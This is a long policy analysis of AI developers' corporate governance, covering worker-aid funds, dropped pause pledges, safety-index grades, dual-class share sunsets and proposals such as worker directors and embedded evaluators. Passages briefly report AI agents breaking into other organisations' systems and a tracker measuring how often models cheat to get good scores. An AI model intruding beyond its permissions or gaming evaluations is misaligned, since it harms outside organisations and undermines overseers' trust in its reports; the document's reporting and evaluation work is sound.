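Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed money to addressing AI's effects on jobs. WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic pledged $200 million for research on policies that might help and $150 million for a national fellowship. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic pays the fellows and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each. The hosts also get free credits for Claude, so the programme introduces Anthropic's product to hundreds of potential customers.

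The OpenAI Foundation committed an initial $250 million in May to research on the labour market, help for displaced workers and new ways to share AI's economic gains, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*. That is about 0.13% of the value of its stake in OpenAI Group after the March funding round. The day before the announcement, Altman told a conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers* (2026).

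OpenAI's other grants are smaller or have a different purpose. In November OpenAI announced a £1 million donation to train up to 25,000 young people in the UK in AI skills, or £40 each. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million, but the money is for community services, the arts and local journalism.

Both companies have also offered a share of the business, which is a much larger contribution. Liu (2026) reported in *Anthropic commits 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic planned, if shareholders approved, to put 5% of its shares into a fund that may address job displacement. Hindustan Times put Anthropic's market value at around $2 trillion on its first day of trading, which would make those shares worth about $100 billion, or 500 times Anthropic's research fund. At the lower estimate of $1.3 trillion, based on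 that day's closing price, the shares would be worth $65 billion. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline.

Shareholders would bear most of the cost. If newly issued shares made up the fund's 5%, an investor who had owned 1% of Anthropic would own 0.95%. Protecting leaders from investors is supposed to make this kind of generosity possible. But Anthropic announced the plan a month before it listed, so new investors could consider it when deciding what to pay. An adviser on public offerings told Liu that the announcement was also "beneficial from an image perspective".

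The fund would not give workers any power over Anthropic. According to thezvi, it would be a wholly owned company, and its shares would have no votes while the fund held them. Anthropic also described helping displaced workers as only one possible use of the money, so a call-centre agent who lost a job to Claude would have no right to any of it.

OpenAI offered the US government 5% of its shares, according to UNN's *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. The stake would be worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. OpenAI reportedly made the offer to win the Trump administration's support. Altman had also discussed a public wealth fund with Senator Bernie Sanders.

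Dario Amodei has suggested that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, the government could pay everyone a basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. Such taxes could cost Anthropic a lot, but they would apply to its competitors too, so Anthropic could help workers without falling behind OpenAI.

AI companies want Australia to relax its copyright law so that they can train models on books and music. Arts organisations told an Australian inquiry that artists might then go unpaid, KBC reported. An Anthropic representative replied that the company had "never tried to dictate" to Australia on the subject.

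There is less evidence of what Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have done for displaced workers, though they may have spent money on them. There is least evidence of help for contracted data workers, who label data or rate a model's answers for subcontractors. None of the funds described here is reported to cover them. A developer could help these workers without new laws or more research by requiring better pay and conditions in its contracts with subcontractors.

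### People exposed to AI's risks

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

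OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the industry's voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

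Under Anthropic's new condition, the pledge to pause no longer applies when a competitor is close behind. That is when a developer is under the most pressure to cut corners, so it is also when the pledge would be most useful. The case for dropping the pledge is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead.

Anthropic refused the US Department of War's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost its contract with the department as a result, according to the Future of Life Institute.

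Despite the refusal, Anthropic remained willing to do some military work. When journalists asked about the company's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used its system. He said the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. People in the path of such a strike are among those most exposed to the risks of AI, and they have no way to question the company.

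OpenAI also has a contract with the Pentagon. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to disclose whether the Foundation's safety committee had reviewed it.

Anthropic told investors about other sacrifices. According to The Straits Times, its filing cited restricting access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cyber capabilities, and choosing not to develop image and video generators. Anthropic said that not developing the generators left more computing power for its research and safety priorities. That may be true, but a company short of computing power could make the same choice for commercial reasons.

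Anthropic's leaders also released Fable 5 to the public in June, with safeguards that the company considered sufficient. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' cyber capabilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI again halted training, this time of its latest models, the Associated Press reported.

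These pauses used up time in a close race, so they are better evidence than a policy document. But they followed incidents that had already harmed other organisations, and OpenAI had passed up earlier chances to stop. After its agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, it fixed the server and resumed cyber tests three days later. The attack on Hugging Face came soon afterwards. OpenAI also restarted its largest training run before it had updated its safety framework to specify the safeguards such a dangerous model needed, according to Not For Private Gain.

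When Anthropic went public in November, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident they were safe. He added that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported. He stated no exception for competitors.

Anthropic was more guarded in its prospectus. thezvi reads it as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The prospectus also says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to build better AI. This is compatible with Amodei's statement if he meant he would delay a particular model for more tests, but not if he meant he would let competitors pull far ahead.

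Anthropic could afford a delay. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and expected another $79 billion from the listing. But it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and it would have to pay for much of that even if a long pause left its data centres idle. The founders' votes protect them from shareholders who dislike that, but don't release the company from those commitments.

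### Independent safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, is the broadest independent comparison of how developers behave. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Each company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

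| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

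The other four companies were Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). All nine got their lowest or close to their lowest grades on existential safety, which covers plans for preventing a catastrophe from very advanced AI. Even Anthropic, the highest scorer overall, got a D+ on it.

The index relies mostly on what companies disclose, which the institute cannot verify. It also gives companies credit for answering the institute's questionnaire, which xAI did not do this time. None of the 37 indicators concerns displaced workers or contracted data workers. The evidence predates OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed.

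The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December, rates how models behave rather than how companies do. One test measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without completing its task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two of Anthropic's latest Claude models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's newer Gemini 4 models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing.

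Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but the tracker is not fully independent of OpenAI.

### Structure beside conduct

Microsoft and Amazon are useful for comparison because ordinary shareholders can replace their leaders. The index does not grade either company, but it names Microsoft as an example of a large company that is open about its whistleblowing system, and says such companies sometimes publish annual statistics. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that Microsoft and Amazon joined Anthropic, OpenAI and others in urging a rapid move to stronger encryption, which required little sacrifice from them.

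| Developer | Who can replace its leaders | A cost it accepted | A cost it avoided or put off | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust and the founders | Lost a Pentagon contract | Dropped its pledge to pause | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Delayed its largest training run | Told Australia about a breach weeks after discovering it | 2.28 |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | No clear example | Weakened its pledge to pause | 2.01 |
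| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Settled over child safety, during a trial | Resisted child-safety proposals for years | 1.32 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | No clear example | Ended xAI's public benefit status | 0.65 |
| Microsoft | Ordinary shareholders | No clear example | No clear example | Not graded |
| Amazon | Ordinary shareholders | No clear example | No clear example | Not graded |

"No clear example" means that the public evidence is thin, and these companies may well have made costly decisions that attracted less attention.

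Of the five developers, the two whose directors answer to a body with a public purpose have the highest scores. That could easily be a coincidence, because those two would take the top two places one time in ten even if structure had nothing to do with the scores.

The result also follows partly from the index's design, because the index grades company structure. But averaging only the other five areas, without the governance grades, leaves the five developers in the same order.

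Founder control alone does not predict a low score. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all have founders with supervoting shares, yet Google DeepMind scored more than three times as high as xAI and was closer to Anthropic than to xAI. Ordinary investors cannot remove the founders in either case, so this does not explain the difference between Google DeepMind's score and xAI's.

### Did protection make the difference?

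The founders' values may explain both Anthropic's trust and its refusal of the Pentagon's demand. The founders left OpenAI in 2020, created the trust to protect their new company's mission, and have at times differed from other companies in pursuit of their vision of AI safety. They might have refused the demand under any structure. If Musk had given xAI a similar trust, xAI would not necessarily have behaved like Anthropic.

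The timing does not suggest that Anthropic's current structure caused its decisions either. When Anthropic dropped the pause pledge, the founders did not yet have their special share, and the company had not announced that directors chosen by the trust were a majority. Those directors became a majority in April, but in its October prospectus Anthropic still made a slowdown conditional on what the rest of the industry did.

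Protection from removal can explain a costly decision only if someone who could otherwise have removed the leaders opposed it. There is little public evidence that Anthropic's investors objected to losing the Pentagon contract or to forgoing image generators. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its mission might reduce investors' returns, yet its shares opened 34% above the offer price. Investors may have thought the mission would cost them little, or even that a reputation for safety would attract customers. If so, they might have accepted the same decisions even with the power to remove the founders.

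Protection may still matter later. A founder who has never needed to overrule investors might need to if a dangerous model were worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The decisions of 2026 don't show how Amodei or Altman would act then.

Competition has affected nearly all these companies. Meta's payments and time limits depend partly on its competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said they could support slowing or pausing development, but only if other leading companies, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Even leaders who cannot be voted out are apparently unwilling to make a large sacrifice alone, but they are more willing to support rules that bind everyone. Anthropic has donated to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for safety transparency requirements on developers like itself, and OpenAI told the Australian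 inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting of AI security incidents.

Public pressure explains much of the better conduct as well. Meta settled only after the trial had begun, and OpenAI became quicker to disclose breaches after Australia's prime minister criticised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the US government has also set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. A developer that hires its first auditor this month may be doing so to meet the deadline, so the hire would be little evidence of whether protected leaders are more responsible.

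Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. This is still the best example of a trustee, nonprofit director or controlling founder changing a decision for outsiders' benefit. There is no comparable account of the committee stopping the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack or ordering the pauses that followed. OpenAI has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier incidents.

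Anthropic's trustees have chosen directors, but there is no public account of them delaying a model or changing a policy. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees persuade the chief executive in private or never disagree with him.

The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a model's release independently of the executives. Page and Brin could replace Alphabet's board if they disagreed with a release, but there is no public sign that they have used that power for safety reasons.

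The clearest change at a founder-controlled developer reduced its obligations to people outside the company. Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with a stated purpose of creating a positive impact on society and the environment. It ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it, and its court filings continued to describe it as a benefit corporation for at least another year, according to the Future of Life Institute. Nevada law requires benefit corporations to report every year on the public benefit they provide, so xAI no longer had to file those reports after the change.

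## Proposals to limit how long and how far leaders are protected

Investor groups and legal scholars have proposed ways to end or narrow a founder's control. They mostly had shareholders in mind, and many of their proposals predate the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Several rely on a sunset clause, which ends special voting rights after a set period or a specified event.

| Design | What triggers it | Who acts | What changes |
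|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | A listing, or a new law | An exchange or legislature | The founder's votes match the founder's shareholding |
| Time-based sunset | A set number of years after listing | Nobody, unless shareholders vote for an extension | The extra votes end |
| Departure-based sunset | The founder dies or resigns | Nobody | The extra votes end |
| Ownership-based sunset | The founder's stake falls below a minimum | Nobody | The extra votes end |
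| Separate vote | A chosen matter, such as a deal with the founder | Outside shareholders | The founder cannot decide the matter alone |
| Safety-failure rule | A serious incident of a kind defined in advance | An independent body | The leader loses the job or the extra votes |

### The case against permanent control

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) argues that even if a founder is the best person to run a company when it goes public, the founder is less likely to remain the best as time passes, because founders age and industries change. Many founders also sell shares while keeping their votes, so they lose less money when they make bad decisions.

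Their main example is Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom through supervoting shares from 1990. In 2016, when he was 93, a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer stand, read or speak coherently. Public investors owned about 90% of the company's equity but had no say in who controlled it, and a settlement left Redstone in control. The founders of Snap, which makes Snapchat, were 26 and 28 when it went public with a share structure that could keep them in control for fifty years. Anthropic's founder share has no expiry date either, and Dario and Daniela Amodei were 43 and 39 when the company went public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

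Founders have little reason to give up control voluntarily, even when doing so would make the company more valuable. Suppose Meta's value would rise by 4.4%, or about $75 billion, if Mark Zuckerberg gave up his extra votes. He owns 13.5% of the equity, so he would gain about $10 billion. If control is worth more than that to him, he will keep it, and the other shareholders will miss out on about $65 billion.

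Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that supervoting shares expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless a majority of shareholders unaffiliated with the founder vote to extend them.

### How value changes with age

The evidence for a time limit comes mainly from studies of market value. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, studied US companies that listed between 1980 and 2019, including 695 with dual-class shares. They matched 563 of these with similar companies that had one vote per share and compared them using Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets.

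At the end of the year they listed, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, about 14% higher than the 2.81 average at the others. In estimates that adjusted for other differences between the companies, the dual-class companies had a higher q through the sixth year, but from the seventh year their q was about 0.2 lower. Only those run by founders younger than 49 had a higher q at listing. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity had widened.

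Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely of 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Young dual-class companies were worth about 9% more than comparable companies, but that advantage had roughly disappeared by the time they matured. When mature companies announced that they would return to equal votes, their shares rose 4.4% more than expected, the figure used in the Meta example. Investors did not react when young companies made the same announcement.

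Companies choose their own share structures, so these comparisons cannot prove that unequal votes caused the decline. A study of Belgium, which abolished dual-class shares in 1934, comes closer to a natural experiment. Shareholders reacted well to the ban at companies that had adopted unequal votes late in their history, and slightly badly at those that had them from the start. Adams and Ferreira still consider the evidence on how unequal votes affect company value inconclusive.

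Even if unequal voting rights lower a company's value after seven years, the loss falls on investors. A developer's share price could rise because it had cut its safety tests, so these studies cannot show whether a time limit would make anyone outside the company safer.

### Sunsets that founders can avoid

About two-thirds of the dual-class companies in Kim and Michaely's study already had a sunset clause, but most of these clauses applied only if the founder transferred shares or sold too many. A founder can avoid triggering them by keeping enough stock. Only 15% of the dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015 had moved to equal votes by the end of the study. Kim and Michaely suggest triggers that founders cannot control, such as a certain age or a loss in a periodic vote of the other shareholders.

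An ownership-based sunset can still limit how far a founder's votes exceed his stake. Meta's plan for nonvoting shares would let Zuckerberg sell half his stake, leaving him with about 6.75% of the equity, and keep all his votes. If Meta's charter ended his extra votes when his equity fell below 10%, he could not sell that much without losing control.

A departure-based sunset prevents a founder from passing control to an unqualified heir, but it doesn't end the protection of a founder who refuses to leave. Anthropic's founder share combines a departure trigger with an ownership trigger, since it depends on enough founders remaining eligible and, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), on their keeping a minimum number of shares.

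### Who could impose a limit

The New York Stock Exchange banned dual-class companies, whose shares carry unequal votes, for about sixty years, until the mid-1980s. Since 1994 the US exchanges have let dual-class companies list, but a listed company may not reduce its existing shareholders' voting rights.

The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large investors, wants one vote per share. It asked stock exchanges to stop listing companies with unequal votes. When they did not respond, it proposed a compromise, set out in *Petition to NYSE on Multiclass Sunset Provisions* (Bertsch, Borrus and Mahoney, 2018). Newly listed companies with unequal votes would have to move to one vote per share within seven years. Shareholders could extend the unequal votes for up to seven years at a time, but only if a majority of each class of shares approved, with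 each share counting for one vote.

CII counted 25 US companies that had listed since 2004 with time-based sunsets, set at three to 20 years. Four had already moved to equal votes without trouble. These companies show that a time limit does not stop every founder from going public, although Adams and Ferreira cite research showing that founder-controlled companies are less likely than others to accept a limit.

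Exchanges compete for listings, so each has a reason not to act first. When Hong Kong's exchange began to allow unequal votes in 2018, it required the extra votes to end when their holder left but rejected a time limit, partly because the US exchanges didn't require one. It also argued that control should not change on an arbitrary date. CII replied that US companies with time limits had made the change smoothly, and that the date could move because a founder could give up the extra votes earlier or shareholders could vote for an extension.

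In 2019 CII asked the US securities regulator to seek the legal authority to require sunsets on dual-class shares, according to IR Impact's *CII ramps up pursuit of dual-class sunsets* (2019). It also proposed writing a seven-year limit into Delaware's corporation law, as National Law Review reported. A Delaware limit would not cover SpaceX, which is a Texas company, and other founders could threaten to follow it out of Delaware.

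CII's petition to the exchanges covered only future listings. In May 2026, Open MIC urged investors to press for limits while AI companies were still writing their terms, but SpaceX and Anthropic have both listed since then. Among the main developers, a rule for future listings could now affect only OpenAI.

Founders reply that investors may remove them for bad reasons. Elon Musk objected that he could be "ousted because of some asinine recommendations" from ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investors on how to vote. Anthropic says its founders are uniquely suited to protect its mission. Founders can also point to Google, which listed in 2004. A seven-year sunset would have ended its founders' extra votes in 2011, before it bought DeepMind in 2014, and investors who disliked spending on AI research might then have been able to block that spending.

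### More votes for outside shareholders

If Meta had one vote per share, Zuckerberg would have 13.5% of the vote and other investors could replace him. Musk would be much harder to remove from SpaceX under the same rule, because he reportedly owns 42% of the equity. If holders of 70% of the other shares voted, he would have just over half the votes cast.

Investors who can remove a chief executive can also press for profit. Legal experts warned in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that the commercial demands of being a listed company could affect decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. The Los Angeles Times reported that on the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei compared the company's pace to driving at 90 miles an hour when it could drive at 200. Shareholders with enough votes could replace him with someone willing to move faster.

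The best argument that investors might favour caution is that large pension funds own shares in thousands of companies, so they would lose heavily if one developer's accident damaged the whole economy, even if that developer had been profitable. But there is little sign yet that investors vote this way. In 2026, investors other than the founders mostly voted against proposals on AI, child safety and human rights at Meta and Alphabet.

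Separate votes would take less power from founders. A founder would still control most decisions, but other shareholders would have to approve certain ones, such as a new class of shares or the re-election of independent directors. At Meta, the director John Elkann would probably have lost such a vote in 2026, because most of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg apparently went against Elkann. Neither design would give a vote to displaced workers or people exposed to AI's risks.

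### A seven-year sunset at Anthropic

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, so a seven-year sunset would apply by 19 November 2033. Its effect would depend on whether it covered only the founder share or also the trust's share.

If the limit covered only the founder share, the founders would lose their fixed 50.1% of the general vote. Financial Express reported that each of the seven would hold about 3.2% of the class A shares after the listing, or roughly 22% together. If they gave away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, their combined vote could fall below 5%. But donating shares does not always mean giving up the votes. Amodei, for example, already votes 4.6 million shares held by charitable funds.

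Other class A holders could then elect three of the seven directors, block a merger or pass a shareholder proposal. They might need several annual meetings to fill all three seats, because the board is due to become staggered when the founder share ends. They could eventually vote Amodei off the board, but they could not dismiss him as chief executive without support from directors in the trust's four seats.

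The sunset could also change who can overrule the trust. According to NPR, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. If the founder share counts towards that majority, the founders can currently reach it on their own. After a sunset, they would need about 36% of the other class A votes, based on their current holdings, so the trust would be harder for them to dissolve. But if the requirement for the founders' approval ended along with the founder share, investors could dissolve the trust without them.

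CII's own wording would probably end the trust's power too. Bertsch and colleagues define unequal voting as any structure in which a shareholder's portion of the votes differs from its portion of the equity, and they include special certificates that carry votes but no economic rights. The trust's class T share fits that description. If every share carried one vote, including those held by Google and Amazon, investors could elect the whole board and replace Amodei. The founders would have about 14% of the vote, and no body with a public purpose would choose any directors.

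Shareholders could extend the structure, but every class would have to agree. The main holders of class N shares are Amazon and Google, which competes with Anthropic, and they might be able to end the trust's power by blocking an extension. A sunset meant to make founders removable while keeping the trust would need to exempt overseers with no financial interest in the company.

Seven years is also a long time in AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that some people developing AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, and the founders would keep their votes throughout that period.

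### Removal after a safety failure

A rule triggered by a safety failure would address risks to outsiders more directly. Existing proposals contain parts of such a rule. Adams and Ferreira describe a suggestion by the economists Thomas Chemmanur and Yawen Jiao that supervoting shares lose votes at companies that persistently perform badly. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on their boards. A charter or law could combine these ideas by suspending the founder's extra votes after a serious incident while an independent committee decides whether the chief executive stays.

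At Meta, the rule would have to suspend Zuckerberg's votes, because he could otherwise replace the directors and return. At SpaceX, it would also have to override the provision that lets only class B holders remove Musk. Musk is unlikely to agree to that, so it would probably take legislation.

Defining a serious incident is difficult. A rule that required deaths or very large losses would apply too late to protect the people it was meant for. If the rule covered any incident in which a model broke into another organisation's systems, Sam Altman and Amodei could have lost their jobs in the summer of 2026, even though their companies had the highest overall scores in the Future of Life Institute's index.

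Automatic dismissal would also give leaders a strong reason to hide incidents. OpenAI told Australia about a breach that the government might never have discovered, and Altman would have had much more to lose from that disclosure if it could have led to his dismissal. A review by the committee would be safer than automatic dismissal, especially if the penalty for concealing an incident were heavier than the penalty for reporting one. The committee would also need its own investigators so that it didn't have to rely on the chief executive's staff for evidence.

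### Protecting and publishing the trust agreement

Other proposals would strengthen the people who oversee a leader. A trust that founders cannot easily dissolve makes a chief executive easier to remove, because trustees can oppose him without risking their own powers.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that Anthropic's founders and employees could "ally" against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests. All seven founders must agree to dissolve the trust, which offers some protection because any one of them can block this. But all seven are part of the group the trust is supposed to check. Requiring the consent of someone outside the company would protect the trustees better, and a long waiting period would at least stop the founders from dissolving the trust during a dispute.

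Making the trust impossible to change would create a different problem, because its trustees choose their own successors. AI Lab Watch, which published the essay questioning whether the trust was powerless, accepted that another group might need to intervene if the trust collapsed or acted illegitimately, and did not argue for giving the trust as much power as possible.

It mainly asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, including the votes needed to change the trust's powers, and to commit to announcing any changes. As a fallback, it suggested that an auditor could read the agreement and report on it. Anthropic had not published the agreement as of early October 2026.

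Outsiders can already get some of Anthropic's governing documents without its help. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the company's charter documents from the State of Delaware and shared them online (Willison 2026). Publishing the trust agreement as well would let outsiders see how easily Amodei and his co-founders could escape the trustees' oversight, though it would give outsiders no power over him.

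## Proposals to give outsiders seats, votes and inspection rights

Publishing Anthropic's trust agreement would help outsiders judge how well the trustees can check Dario Amodei, but it would still leave any action to the trustees. Other proposals would let outsiders choose some directors, block certain decisions, inspect the company or advise it. AI developers have begun to accept inspection and have experimented with taking advice from outsiders. None of the main developers lets displaced workers, contracted data workers or the public choose a director.

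### Workers on the board

In Germany, employees elect a third of the supervisory board at most companies with more than 500 employees, and half of it at those with more than 2,000. This board appoints and dismisses the executives. Even where employees elect half the board, shareholders can still prevail because they can choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a guide for AI developers, recommends moving towards this system, known as codetermination. It suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could start with worker-run committees, and it argues that support and testing staff should have a voice as well as elite engineers.

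The best evidence on worker directors comes from a change in German law. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the board seats. A reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while existing ones had to keep their worker directors. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, 2021) compared companies incorporated just before the change with those incorporated just after.

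The researchers found that companies with worker directors built up more capital, such as machinery and buildings. Opponents of codetermination had predicted that owners would invest less if workers could claim more of the returns. The companies also outsourced less work. The researchers found little or no effect on wages and no clear effect on profits.

Worker directors therefore seem compatible with heavy investment, which AI developers need. But the study's evidence is mainly about small companies where workers held a minority of the seats. It also measured effects on the companies and their staff, and people outside could easily fare differently. If an AI developer outsourced less, some contracted data workers might become employees with a vote, while others might lose their contracts. A call-centre agent whose employer buys a chatbot would have no vote either way.

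Dismissing Amodei takes four of the seven votes on Anthropic's board. If the staff elected two of the three directors whom the founders now choose, one of those two could supply the fourth vote when one of the trust's four directors refused to support the dismissal. But the staff might well elect people who support Amodei. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their influence to bring Sam Altman back.

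OpenAI could add worker directors without making Altman easier to dismiss, because under its bylaw on dismissal, only the votes of directors who are not employees count.

Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk could refuse to give workers board seats unless a law required it. The Accountable Capitalism Act, which Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced in 2018 but Congress did not pass, would have let employees elect at least 40% of the directors of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. It would also have required those companies to obtain a federal charter, so they could not have avoided this rule by reincorporating from Delaware to Texas.

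Employees can also gain power through their shares. When the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks listed in 2021, it gave employees stock with ten times the votes of ordinary shares, and *Shared Code* expected employees to gain control of the board over time. Anthropic's class E shares also give its employees some votes. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that employees may lack the information to make company decisions, and that a small, highly paid group with a lot of money at stake may not act in the public interest.

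### Public appointees and safety experts

A government, a trade union federation or a consumer group could also name directors. The US president used to name five of the 18 directors of Fannie Mae, a mortgage company that Congress created and shareholders owned. The shareholders' 13 directors could outvote the president's five, who did not prevent an accounting scandal that emerged in 2004. The White House stopped filling the seats that year, and Congress abolished them in 2008.

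At Anthropic, outsiders would gain more from naming trustees. If the trust decides by majority, any three of its five trustees can choose four of the seven directors. A public body that named three trustees could therefore get the chief executive dismissed if the new directors agreed. The trustees now elect their own successors, so Anthropic would first have to change the trust's terms. The founders could later try to dissolve the trust if they disliked the appointees.

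*Shared Code* proposes a stakeholder council whose members would rotate between experts and the public. The council could hold a board seat or have its powers set out in a contract with the company. With a single seat, the council's director could not dismiss anyone, but would see the board's papers and could challenge the chief executive directly. The director would owe the company the usual duties, including confidentiality, and so might be unable to tell the council about the most worrying things in those papers.

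Fan and Nguyen want state law to require AI startups to have a safety committee with three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. They model it on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. The committee would recommend safety rules to the board, require periodic audits and consult experts inside and outside the company.

Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could publish a list of candidates. The association represents investors in startups, so outsiders might doubt that its list was neutral. The proposal also doesn't change how boards are elected, so at a company like SpaceX, Musk could choose the three experts and replace any he was unhappy with. A law for startups might not even apply to Meta or Alphabet, and a state law would give founders another reason to reincorporate elsewhere.

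Companies that share power voluntarily can take it back. Visa began as a cooperative of banks, and *Shared Code* credits that structure with winning the banks' trust. But Visa later became an ordinary investor-owned company.

### A share with a veto

A golden share lets its holder block certain decisions without owning much of the company. The US government obtained one in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. The president can use it to stop the company from moving its headquarters, sending production abroad or closing certain plants early. That September, according to The Wall Street Journal, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the commerce secretary warned that the president would use his veto.

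A similar share at an AI developer could let the government block the release of a model that had failed an agreed safety test. The 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered the US government would be worth far more, but other shareholders could easily outvote the government. The developer could still get around the veto by weakening the test or by using the model internally, as in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

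Governments also have their own interests. The US Department of War demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model in 2026, and a government with a veto over releases could block them until it got what it wanted. *Shared Code* suggests giving the share to an outside organisation committed to the company's values, which could use it as an emergency brake for specific violations of the company's mission. However, the company would probably choose that organisation, which would have to be willing to fight the company's founder.

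A company can cause serious harm even when workers and a government share power over it, as Volkswagen did. Workers' representatives hold ten of the 20 seats on its supervisory board, and the German state of Lower Saxony names two other directors. The state also has 20% of the shareholder votes, enough to block major decisions. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. The worker directors did not represent the people who breathed the extra pollution, and a board vote does not help directors stop a practice they don't know about.

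### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. These evaluators work for outside organisations but are supposed to have access similar to an employee's.

Before that, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before release or reviewed what the company had written about it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger of AI automating AI research.

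Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on how a company monitors its models, which an outsider cannot learn from the model alone. Apollo evaluates models, so it has an interest in wider access, but the attack supports its argument.

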